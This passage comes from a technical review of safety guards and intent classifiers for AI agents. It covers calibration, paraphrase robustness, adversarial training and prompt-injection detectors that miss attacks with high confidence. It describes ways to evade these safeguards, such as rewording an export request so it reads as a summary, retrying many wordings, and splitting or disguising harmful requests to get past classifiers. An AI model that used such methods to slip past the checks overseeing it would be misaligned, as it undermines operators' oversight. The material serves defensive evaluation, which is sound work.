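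Words typical of prompt injections caused fewer false alarms. Among harmless prompts containing three such words, Qwen3Guard flagged 3.5%, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 10.6%, and LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Average confidence in these false alarms was 78% for Qwen3Guard and 71% for Granite Guardian, so a system that blocked prompts only above 90% confidence would probably have let many of them through.

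The same comparison could in principle work for intents, by estimating how likely the user's words are under each intent, such as reading, exporting or deleting something. LLaDA-Guard runs three times for each of its two labels, so a classifier with ten intent classes would need 30 runs per request. Lek and colleagues tested only the safe and unsafe labels.

### Why written reasoning can ruin a score

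Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports a lower ECE for ResponseGuard, which classifies an AI's answer as safe or harmful. ResponseGuard turns the answer, the request and any image into one vector. It then calculates a probability from that vector's relative similarity to two learned examples of "safe" and four of "harmful".

ResponseGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. ResponseGuard still got 17.2% of cases wrong, but its confidence scores indicated which cases were likely to be wrong, which is information an agent needs if it asks the user when it is unsure. Deferring the least confident half of the cases to someone else reduced the error rate on the rest to 5.5%.

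Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, which writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before it gives a verdict. GuardReasoner-VL put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the verdict. The verdict token is then close to certain even when the case is ambiguous. Kim and Kang's finding that token scores depend on the preceding text is consistent with this explanation.

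A developer can't set a useful threshold with such scores. For example, a guard might flag 800 of 1,000 harmful answers and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, all with a score of 1. If the developer can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%, or 10 harmless answers, raising the threshold doesn't help, because the 100 false alarms have the same score as the 800 correct flags. The developer could act on a random tenth of the flags, but that would catch only about 80 harmful answers, with about 10 false alarms. GuardReasoner-VL lost about nine-tenths of its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

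Running the guard several times and counting the verdicts wouldn't recover much information either. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL write new reasoning for the same input, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, which judges harm rather than intent, so this may not hold for every model that reasons before naming an intent. A developer can easily check a given model by plotting its scores. If nearly all are at 0 or 1, the thresholds in the design have almost no effect.

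### The same guards on records of agents at work

Agents produce text that looks very different from a user's prompt. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on ATBench, a benchmark that contains records of agents using tools. The guard reads the available tools, the agent's calls and their results, and decides whether the agent did anything unsafe.

| Guard | Trained mainly on | F1 | ECE |
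|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | prompts and answers | 9.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | prompts and answers | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | prompts and answers | 7.3% | 38.9% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | violations of a given policy | 7.1% | 45.0% |
| DynaGuard 4B | violations of a given policy | 60.5% | 22.0% |
| AgentDoG 4B | records of agents | 71.1% | 33.6% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | all formats, including records of agents | 66.4% | 7.9% |

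The smallest Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4.5% and 7.5% on four sets of ordinary prompts, with an F1 of at least 74.7%. On the agents' records, its F1 was below 10% and its ECE was 49.2%. Training on agents' records improves classification but doesn't fix calibration. AgentDoG, which was trained this way, had the highest F1 on ATBench, but its scores were still off by 33.6 points on average.

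Pham and colleagues built UniGuard by training the smallest Qwen3Guard further on 1,000 safety cases. They rewrote each case in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's tool calls. During training, UniGuard pays a penalty when its confidence in one version doesn't match how well it does on the others:

$$0.2 \cdot \max(0,\, c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1 \cdot \max(0,\, r - c - 0.05)^2$$

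Here $c$ is the model's confidence on one version of a case, and $r$ is the average probability it gives the right label on other versions. When $c$ is 0.95 and $r$ is 0.70, the penalty is 0.008. Swapping the values halves the penalty to 0.004, because the formula penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

Without this penalty, UniGuard's F1 on ATBench was almost the same, at 66.0%, but its ECE was 26.4%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 22.4%.

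Pham and colleagues then chose a threshold on their own data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. With that threshold, UniGuard decided 73% of cases on ATBench, and the version without the penalty decided only 34%. But the version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, 87.5% against 75.0%. An operator who wanted few mistakes and had plenty of reviewers might therefore prefer the worse-calibrated guard.

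UniGuard was trained on synthetic records of agents, though not in ATBench's format, so its result doesn't show that a guard can handle an entirely new kind of input. All these guards also judged what an agent had already done, whereas an intent classifier judges the request before the agent acts. Qwen3Guard's drop in performance is still a reason not to assume that an intent classifier with a low ECE on chatbot requests will be well calibrated on requests to an agent, which may include file names, earlier tool results and several steps.

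### One guard, several published errors

Three of these studies tested some of the same guards on the same public datasets, and their ECEs disagree:

| Guard and dataset | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | not tested |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% | not tested |
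| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% | not tested |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, ToxicChat | not tested | 15.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, OpenAI Moderation | not tested | 28.8% | 4.5% |

Part of the difference for Qwen3Guard may come from Lek and colleagues running it in "strict" mode. Their F1 scores for it are also more than ten points lower than those of Pham and colleagues. The differences for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have no equally obvious explanation, though the teams may have used different instructions, bins or ways of computing the score.

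On the datasets and methods of Lek and colleagues, WildGuard had 10.9% and LLaDA-Guard had 8.75%, a like-for-like gain of about two points. The fall from WildGuard's 14.4% in 2024 to LLaDA-Guard's 8.75% in 2026 therefore overstates the progress made in those two years.

### Closed models and stated confidence

Pham and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reported no ECE for them because the companies' APIs didn't return token probabilities. A developer who uses such a model as a classifier may have to prompt it for a confidence score.

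*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the probabilities stated by 15 leading models using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random but correctly reports its chance of being right.

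*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were also overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If this carries over to intent classification, an agent would ask needless questions about a clear request like "show me this month's records" and be overconfident in its reading of a vague one like "sort out the old records".

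Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates. This finding and Na's can both be true, because Michael and colleagues looked at the confidence that models state, while Na looked at the probability of the verdict token. A reasoning model could write "70% sure" and still give its verdict token a probability of nearly 1.

### Classifiers that name an intent

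There are few direct measurements of calibration for classifiers with many intents, and the two most relevant ones don't cover the classes an office agent needs, such as read, export and delete. Zhu and Wang's classifier has those classes, but they didn't measure its calibration.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters and measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Each model was given a list of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm, and had to choose the right one for each request without any examples.

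On average, the models named the right intent for only 43% of these requests, and none got more than 80% right. An agent relying on the average model would mostly have to ask questions, even if the model's scores were well calibrated. Further training to follow instructions had no consistent effect on calibration, although it improved accuracy in all six pairs of models that Ganesh and colleagues could compare directly.

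For 21 of the 41 models, the most common error was confusing requests to play music with questions about music. This is a nuisance in a voice assistant, but an agent that made the same kind of error with data records could act on them when the user only wanted information.

The confidence measure in this test was approximate. The models could write any text, and Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the whole text as the confidence score. They measured calibration only on this dataset because its labels are short and the models usually wrote valid ones. With longer labels, the models more often wrote text that matched no intent, which makes the score hard to interpret.

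*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* is the most relevant to agents, because two of its eight test datasets cover tool use and another covers voice-assistant intents. It tests models that are given labelled examples in the prompt. Adding examples usually made the models' labels more accurate but sometimes raised the expected calibration error (ECE). On one tool-use dataset, ECE rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

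CalibFormer, the proposed fix, records how confident the model was in its label for each example in the prompt and whether the label was right. A separate network with 610,000 parameters then uses these records to estimate the chance that the next label is right. The network was trained on three language models and ten datasets, none of which appear in the final tests, so a developer wouldn't need to retrain it for a new model or task.

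CalibFormer reduced the average ECE across the test datasets from 18.3% to 6.1% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. The datasets also include toxic comments and medical questions. These reductions are much larger than those from the repairs that Liu and colleagues tried on guards, but CalibFormer needs correctly labelled examples in every prompt.

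CalibFormer estimates only whether the top label is right. Suppose a model gives "read" 0.90, "summarise" 0.06 and "export" 0.04, and CalibFormer estimates that "read" has only a 70% chance of being right. It then adjusts the temperature to bring "read" down to 0.70, which raises "summarise" to about 0.17 and "export" to about 0.13. The method doesn't check whether this split of the remaining 30% is right. The real chance that the request is an export could be anywhere from close to zero, if the model's errors on such requests are nearly all summaries, to close to 30%, if they are nearly all exports.

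## How wording moves a request into a low-risk class

People word the same request in many ways, and a classifier relies mostly on the wording. During training, it learns which words usually appear with each label. A request reworded in the vocabulary of a lower-risk class can therefore get the lower-risk label, even though its effect is the same.

Suppose a user wants a file of last year's records to send to somebody else. They could write "Export all of last year's records as one spreadsheet", or "Give me one document with all of last year's records that I can pass on". Both are exports, but the second sounds like a request for a summary. A very simple classifier might choose between "export" and "summarise" by adding up a weight for each word or phrase:

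| Word or phrase | Weight towards "export" | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| "export" | +3.0 | +3.0 | |
| "spreadsheet" | +1.5 | +1.5 | |
| "all" | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "pass on" | +0.5 | | +0.5 |
| "one document" | −3.5 | | −3.5 |
| Total | | 5.0 | −2.5 |

A total of $s$ gives "export" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 99% for the first request and 8% for the second. The classifier labels the second request "summarise" with a confidence of 0.92, so an agent with a threshold of 0.90 would go ahead. Language models don't add up fixed weights like this, but a single phrase can still have a large effect on them. Lek and colleagues saw guards' scores jump in response to one suspicious phrase.

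These weights may be well calibrated. If most people who ask for "one document" want a summary, 92% of the requests that score like this one are summaries. But an export deliberately worded this way is always in the other 8%. A low ECE on ordinary requests therefore doesn't show how well the classifier will handle requests worded to fool it.

### Ambiguity and deliberate rewording

"Give me last year's records in one document" could mean the user wants a summary or a full copy, and a clarifying question would resolve this. In the earlier version, "all" and "that I can pass on" make it clear to a reader that the user wants a full copy. The classifier misses this but is still confident, so the system won't ask a clarifying question.

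The wording doesn't reveal the motive, since an honest user could easily write the same sentence. But repeated attempts make an error more likely. Suppose 5% of the natural ways to word an export request get a low-risk label. An honest user who writes one request has a 5% chance of getting that label by accident. Someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting it at least once, if the attempts are independent. Similar wordings probably get the same label, so the real figure may be lower, but it will still be well above 5%.

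Sometimes the labels overlap. Many unrelated model families confused playing music with asking about music, so Ganesh and colleagues suspect the label scheme is the cause and suggest defining the labels in the prompt. An office agent needs such definitions too, for example that a "summary" containing every record counts as an export.

### Typing errors, small talk and other languages

Accidental typos can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues added random typos to 500 voice-assistant requests and analysed the 28 models that had got more than 30% of the clean requests right. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the most robust model and by 25.9 for one of the least robust. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, while removing capitals or punctuation made almost no difference.

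Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got 62.4% of clean requests right and lost only 1.3 points, so the two were about equally accurate on requests with typos. Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once, so another random set might change the ranking.

Training on labelled requests seems to help a great deal. In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on CLINC150 and on BANKING77, a set of banking queries with 77 intents. They repeated the training and testing with greetings, background remarks, self-corrections and a few typos added to the queries. The standard version had an F1 of 88.8% on clean banking queries and 87.7% on noisy ones. On CLINC150, the figures were 86.7% and 86.4%.

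Part of the remaining loss depends on how the classifier combines the words into one representation. A version that averaged all the words, which gives a greeting as much weight as the request, lost 2.2 points on the banking queries. A version that learned how much weight to give each word lost 0.4. The training noise differed in style from the test noise, but it was generated by rules, and Bogachov and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic also includes jargon, fragments and uncooperative users.

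High accuracy on valid requests can hide a more serious weakness in handling invalid ones. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) studied requests from network operators, such as placing a program on a machine with at least 2 GB of memory. A language model has to turn each request into exact requirements, or reject it if it is ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported. The dataset has 521 valid requests and 195 invalid ones.

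Ahmed and colleagues used a language model to help rewrite each request in three ways. One version surrounds the request with a few sentences of context, another rewords and reorders it, and the third turns it into a hasty list with typos. A person checked the versions of 100 requests and agreed with 95% of them. The researchers tested four small models with four kinds of prompt each. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points.

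Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the losses. Three of the four models then lost at most 2.5 points of F1 on valid requests, but they still lost 4.4 to 11.4 points on rejecting invalid ones. A developer who tested only valid requests would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

The reasons probably apply to office agents too. Reordering a request or breaking it into a list made contradictions harder to spot, and surrounding a broken fragment with polite sentences made it read like a normal request. When the models wrongly accepted an invalid request, they most often kept one readable part and dropped the rest. An agent that did this with "clear out the June records but don't lose any" might delete the records.

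Paraphrases alone may do less harm than typos. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on general benchmarks, reports that typos and spacing changes lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, while paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little harm and occasionally improved scores. This may be because a machine paraphrase replaces unusual wording with common wording, which would make the task easier. People who rewrite a request to get a milder label have no reason to choose more common wording.

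Changing the language of a request can also change its label. *INJONGO* (2025) tested intent detection in 16 African languages. After fine-tuning, a model whose pre-training had not included Ewe, Twi, Lingala or Wolof scored lower on all four than a model with broader pre-training, by 5.8 points on Ewe, 4.8 on Twi, 1.3 on Lingala and 0.4 on Wolof. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on several languages transfers to new ones much better than fine-tuning on English alone. An organisation whose staff write in several languages should therefore test the classifier separately in each.

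Nobody in these studies was trying to fool the classifier, so the losses from deliberate rewording are probably larger.

### How far scores move when the meaning stays the same

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how paraphrasing an AI's answer changes the safety score that guard models give it. They tested six models from three families: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counted as unsafe. The size of the effect may differ for an intent classifier, which rates users' requests instead of an AI's answers.

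Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. It then paraphrased its answers and checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos discarded the paraphrases that failed this check. For each guard, they counted how many answers had at least one paraphrase that the guard gave the opposite label.

On average, 68% of the answers that a guard labelled unsafe had a paraphrase that it labelled safe. Flips in the other direction affected only 1.6% of the answers labelled safe. The more common flip, from unsafe to safe, is also worse for security because it causes misses. The 68% is a rough figure because the individual percentages seem to be based on only a few dozen answers (59.09%, for instance, is 13 out of 22).

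Some of these flips may also be correct, because the judge was not very reliable at identifying paraphrases. In a test against human ratings, people considered only 64% of the pairs it accepted very similar. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but missed more than 90% of the real paraphrases. The study treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, for example, although only the first excludes everybody. Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 between the two.

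Two sets of human-written paraphrases avoid this problem. One contains different ways to decline a request. Across many prompts, the larger version of Llama Guard gave a standard refusal an average score of 0.999 and "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average of 0.962. For at least one prompt, however, the second refusal scored 0.98 lower than the first. The small difference in averages could reassure a developer, even though one such prompt is enough for someone looking for a weak spot.

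### Training on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all the paraphrases of an answer a similar score. The training needs no human labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases, it computes a target score $\hat{p}$ from the guard's own scores $p_i$ and penalises the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Using the mean as the target reduced flips the most, but partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are spread after converting them to log-odds. They use the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few score much lower, and the 40th if the spread is roughly even.

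If five paraphrases have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.70 and 0.90, their mean is 0.43, but the scores have a long upper tail, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.20. Training then pulls the two high scores down towards the others. If the two high scores were the correct ones, the guard would learn to make the same mistake on all five paraphrases.

In the results table, "unsafe answers that flip" are answers the guard labelled unsafe but with at least one paraphrase it labelled safe. Accuracy and ECE come from BeaverTails, a separate set of human-labelled answers.

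| Guard | Unsafe answers that flip, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | ECE after training and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 68.4% → 71.6% | 28.7% → 18.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 72.5% → 74.6% | 25.6% → 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67% → 47% | 80.1% → 80.5% | 4.7% → 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80% → 65% | 81.2% → 83.3% | 8.7% → 13.0% | 4.5% |
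| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 47.8% → 49.0% | 48.4% → 42.8% | 22.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 47.6% → 48.6% | 48.4% → 44.4% | 23.7% |

Every guard became more consistent, but on average 45% of the answers labelled unsafe still had a paraphrase labelled safe. Flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six guards, rising from 1.6% to 2.6% on average.

Pinneri and Louizos highlight a larger fall, about 58%, in a different flip rate. They sort the original answers into three groups by score, compute the flip rate for each group and average the three. Temperature scaling alone lowers this average from 36% to 21% by moving answers between groups, without changing any labels. The flip rate at the threshold, which fell by about a third, is therefore the better guide to how many misses the training would prevent.

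Training on paraphrases had a mixed effect on calibration. ECE fell for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, by about 35% at most, not the 40% that the paper claims. It rose for both versions of Granite Guardian, which had been the best calibrated. Adding temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE for five of the six guards, but Granite Guardian 2B was better calibrated before either step. So a developer who trains a classifier on paraphrases should measure calibration afterwards and probably refit the temperature.

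A classifier can become more consistent and still be inaccurate. ShieldGemma's flip rate fell by 40% or more, but it was still wrong on more than half of BeaverTails.

The training carried over only partly to new styles. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote the answers as legal prose, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, flips fell for all six guards on answers that had scored 0.25 or less, but rose for three of them on answers that had scored 0.75 or more, reaching 27% for the larger Granite Guardian.

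A developer could adapt this method to an intent classifier by grouping requests that have the same effect. The developer can often test this by comparing which records end up in which file, rather than relying on judgement about whether two sentences mean the same thing. Our two export requests would then belong to the same set even though they share few words.

### Adversarial training and Anthropic's classifiers

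Paraphrase training prepares a classifier for the wordings a paraphrasing model happens to produce. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs the classifier gets wrong, and the developer adds these to the training data with the right labels. The search has to continue after each round, because the retrained classifier still has other weak spots.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented deployed system that people have attacked and improved in this way. They check whether a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would reveal dangerous information about subjects such as chemical weapons, so they classify content rather than kinds of action. Anthropic trains them mostly on synthetic conversations generated from written rules called a "constitution", and pays outside testers to find ways past them.

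*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two types of attack that got past an earlier system in further testing. One spreads a harmful request over a longer text, and the other disguises the answer. The earlier system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, so neither assessed the two together. The new system checks the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing it.

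To save money, Cunningham and colleagues then split the work into two stages. A linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activations, checks every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
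|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Answer read in context | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Here, a serious weakness means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. No attack on the final system succeeded on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the main programme found such attacks on the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

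The savings in compute are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The programmes also differed in their questions and rewards.

The new system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of running in the background on real traffic. That figure includes any real attacks it caught, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the first version, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop must have causes other than the new architecture.

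An intent classifier for agent requests is unlikely to have a false-alarm rate as low as that of Anthropic's classifiers. Ordinary users rarely ask how to make chemical weapons, so Anthropic's classifiers can be strict without blocking many harmless requests. But exports and deletions are routine office work, and many harmless requests resemble risky ones.

Disguising an attack on a chatbot also tends to make the answer worse. In one test, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. Rewording an export request doesn't make the result worse, because the agent can produce the file just as well from the milder wording.

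### What a robustness certificate covers

After either kind of training, some untested wording may still fool the classifier. Certified robustness gives a mathematical guarantee that no change to a request within a stated limit will alter its label. The usual method is randomised smoothing, in which the system makes many randomly altered copies of a request, classifies each one and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the request can't alter it.

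*Text-CRS* (2023) gives the standard formula for random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The label can't change if the input moves by less than $R$. With $\sigma = 1$ and shares of 0.90 and 0.10, $R$ is 1.28. This works for inputs made of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, but a developer can infer little from a distance of 1.28 about which sentences the certificate covers.

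*CERT-ED* (2024) therefore counts edits, meaning words or parts of words that somebody inserts, removes or replaces. It makes the copies by deleting each word with a fixed probability $p_{\text{del}}$. Suppose somebody replaces $k$ words. In a share $p_{\text{del}}^k$ of the copies, all $k$ are gone, so these copies look the same as they would have with the original wording. At worst, all the other copies change their vote. The label is therefore safe if

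$$p_A - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^k) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a deletion probability of 0.9, changing three words can lower the label's share of the votes by at most 27 percentage points, so the label needs more than 77% of the votes to be safe.

Short requests are difficult to protect this way. "Export all of last year's records as one spreadsheet" has nine words. If the system deletes each word with a probability of 0.9, 39% of the copies are empty. If the classifier labels empty text "unknown", "export" can get at most 61% of the votes, which is enough to guarantee the label against one changed word. Under this formula, no deletion probability could guarantee it against more than two. Rewording the request as "Give me one document with all of last year's records that I can pass on" takes ten word changes.

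A wider certificate wouldn't necessarily be better, because changing one word can change what a request does. If a certificate guaranteed the label "read" for every sentence within a one-word edit of "Show the June records", the classifier would also have to label "Delete the June records" as "read".

*SAFER* (2020) largely avoids that problem by covering only replacements from a list of synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for language models, also replaces words with similar ones and covers changes to a small number of words. Certificates like these could show that a request keeps the same label when "download" replaces "export". They don't cover a completely rewritten sentence, which is how someone can make a request to export data sound like a request for a summary.

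## How confident detectors are in the attacks they miss

An agent that asks the user about middling scores would give them a chance to catch a misclassified attack scored 0.40, but would let through one scored 0.01. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measures how three prompt-injection detectors score the attacks they miss. These detectors look for injected instructions rather than classify intents, so their miss rates don't show how often an intent classifier would mistake an export request for a read request. But their scores are softmax outputs, like those of many intent classifiers.

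One detector comes from the security company Protect AI. The other two are versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. All three are free to download, and Biswas used them without further training. Each detector gives every input an attack score between 0 and 1.

### One frozen threshold per detector

Biswas set each detector's threshold so that only 1% of 399 harmless prompts scored above it. The thresholds were 0.028 for Protect AI, 0.004 for Prompt Guard 86M and 0.021 for Prompt Guard 22M. All are far below the common default of 0.5, so each detector flags even inputs with very low scores.

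Biswas then applied these thresholds, unchanged, to four groups of attacks. The first group is 263 direct injections from the same collection as the harmless prompts. The second and third groups are made up of 210 instructions placed at the end of emails and tables from a benchmark called BIPIA. Of these, 60 insert a scam or misinformation, and 150 are "hijacks", which change what the model does without adding anything harmful, for example by making it answer in another language or in emoji. The fourth group is 396 jailbreaks.

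The study's main measure is severity, the average of 1 minus the attack score over the attacks that the detector missed:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i)$$

Here $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the detector's attack score for attack $i$. If a detector misses three attacks and scores them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, severity is (0.99 + 0.98 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.89. Biswas doesn't report severity for groups with fewer than ten misses.

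Biswas also computes a calibration error on attacks alone. It sorts the attacks into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with 1, because every input in this calculation is an attack. No average score can exceed 1, so the formula simplifies:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{attack}} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N_+} \left(1 - \text{conf}(B_b)\right) = 1 - \bar{p}$$

$N_+$ is the number of attacks, $B_b$ is the set of attacks in bin $b$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average score over all attacks, caught or missed. This error doesn't depend on the threshold.

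### Miss rates vary, severity doesn't

| Attacks | Protect AI: missed | Severity | Prompt Guard 86M: missed | Severity | Prompt Guard 22M: missed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 55% | 0.999 | 53% | 0.999 | 84% | 0.996 |
| Harmful text in a document | 65% | 0.995 | 22% | 0.998 | 90% | 0.996 |
| Hijacks in a document | 69% | 0.993 | 69% | 0.998 | 97% | 0.996 |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 0.995 | 1% | only 4 misses | 8% | 0.990 |

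Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever Biswas could estimate it. The larger Prompt Guard caught more attacks than the smaller one in every group, but the attacks it missed got scores just as low as those the smaller one missed.

The detectors also raised many false alarms. Among 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, Protect AI flagged 46%, Prompt Guard 86M 19% and Prompt Guard 22M 13%. Protect AI also flagged 40% of the harmless documents, although its threshold was meant to flag only 1%.

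On hijacks, the three detectors had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63, so they ranked attacks above harmless documents either a little more often than chance or less often. When Biswas reset the thresholds using those harmless documents, again for a 1% false alarm rate, the detectors missed 96% to 100% of the hijacks.

Biswas compared them with a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as a judge. The judge answers whether an input contains an injection, and its score comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It ranked hijacks well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold, with a severity of 1.000. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more hijacks with an acceptable number of false alarms. Because the judge follows instructions, it is also vulnerable to text addressed to it, which raised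 its miss rate from 71% to 81% on a mixed set of attacks.

### Why the average calibration error hides the misses

Prompt Guard 86M was tested on 60 harmful texts in documents and 778 harmless documents. Its expected calibration error (ECE) across the whole set was 0.062, which many developers would accept, but its ECE on the harmful texts alone was 0.907.

An error of 0.907 means that the average attack score was 0.093. The detector missed only 13 of the 60 attacks because its threshold was 0.004, and almost any score is above that. The 60 scores add up to about 5.6, so at most 11 can be 0.5 or higher. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed at least 49 attacks.

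The ECE over all inputs, which here compares attack scores with the actual share of attacks, stays low because few of the inputs are attacks. Biswas proves that it can't limit the risk from confident misses. Suppose a detector misses $m$ attacks out of $N$ inputs and scores each of them at most $e$:

1. For each missed attack, 1 minus the score is at least $1 - e$. Severity is the average of these values, so it is also at least $1 - e$.
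2. If $k$ of the missed attacks fall in a bin of $n$ inputs, they change the share of attacks in that bin by $k/n$. The bin has a weight of $n/N$ in the ECE, so they add at most $k/N$.
3. Adding this up over all bins, the missed attacks contribute at most $m/N$ to the ECE.
4. If the number of harmless inputs grows, $m/N$ shrinks towards zero. Severity doesn't change, because harmless inputs don't enter into it.

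If a detector scores each of 10,000 inputs 0.01, and 10 of them are attacks, all the inputs fall in one bin with an average score of 0.01 and an actual share of attacks of 0.001. The ECE is the difference, 0.009, which looks excellent. But at any threshold above 0.01, the detector misses all ten attacks, and each miss has a severity of 0.99.

If the same detector scored everything 0.001, its ECE would be zero, but its severity and its error on the attacks alone would both be 0.999. The error on attacks alone therefore doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. If a detector scores 100 inputs 0.80 and 80 of them are attacks, it is perfectly calibrated on those inputs, yet its error on the 80 attacks is 0.20. Only a detector that scored every attack 1 would have zero error on attacks alone. The 0.907 is best read as a sign that the detector gave most attacks a low score, which a developer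 still needs to know.

Because ECE can hide confident mistakes, Lek and colleagues also report the share of test examples that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This share measures how often confident errors happen, which severity doesn't. For example, Prompt Guard 22M had almost the same severity on the 33 jailbreaks it missed as on the 220 direct injections it missed. But the share is calculated over all examples, so it also shrinks when attacks are rare.

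A developer could calculate both of Biswas's measures for an intent classifier by collecting real export and deletion requests. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 200 real exports as reads or summaries. If it gave "export" an average probability of 0.20 on those 30, a rule that checks every request with more than a 2% risk would probably catch many of them. If the average was 0.005, the rule would check few of them. The ECE over all requests could be the same in both cases if exports were rare.

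### Harmful wording and document structure

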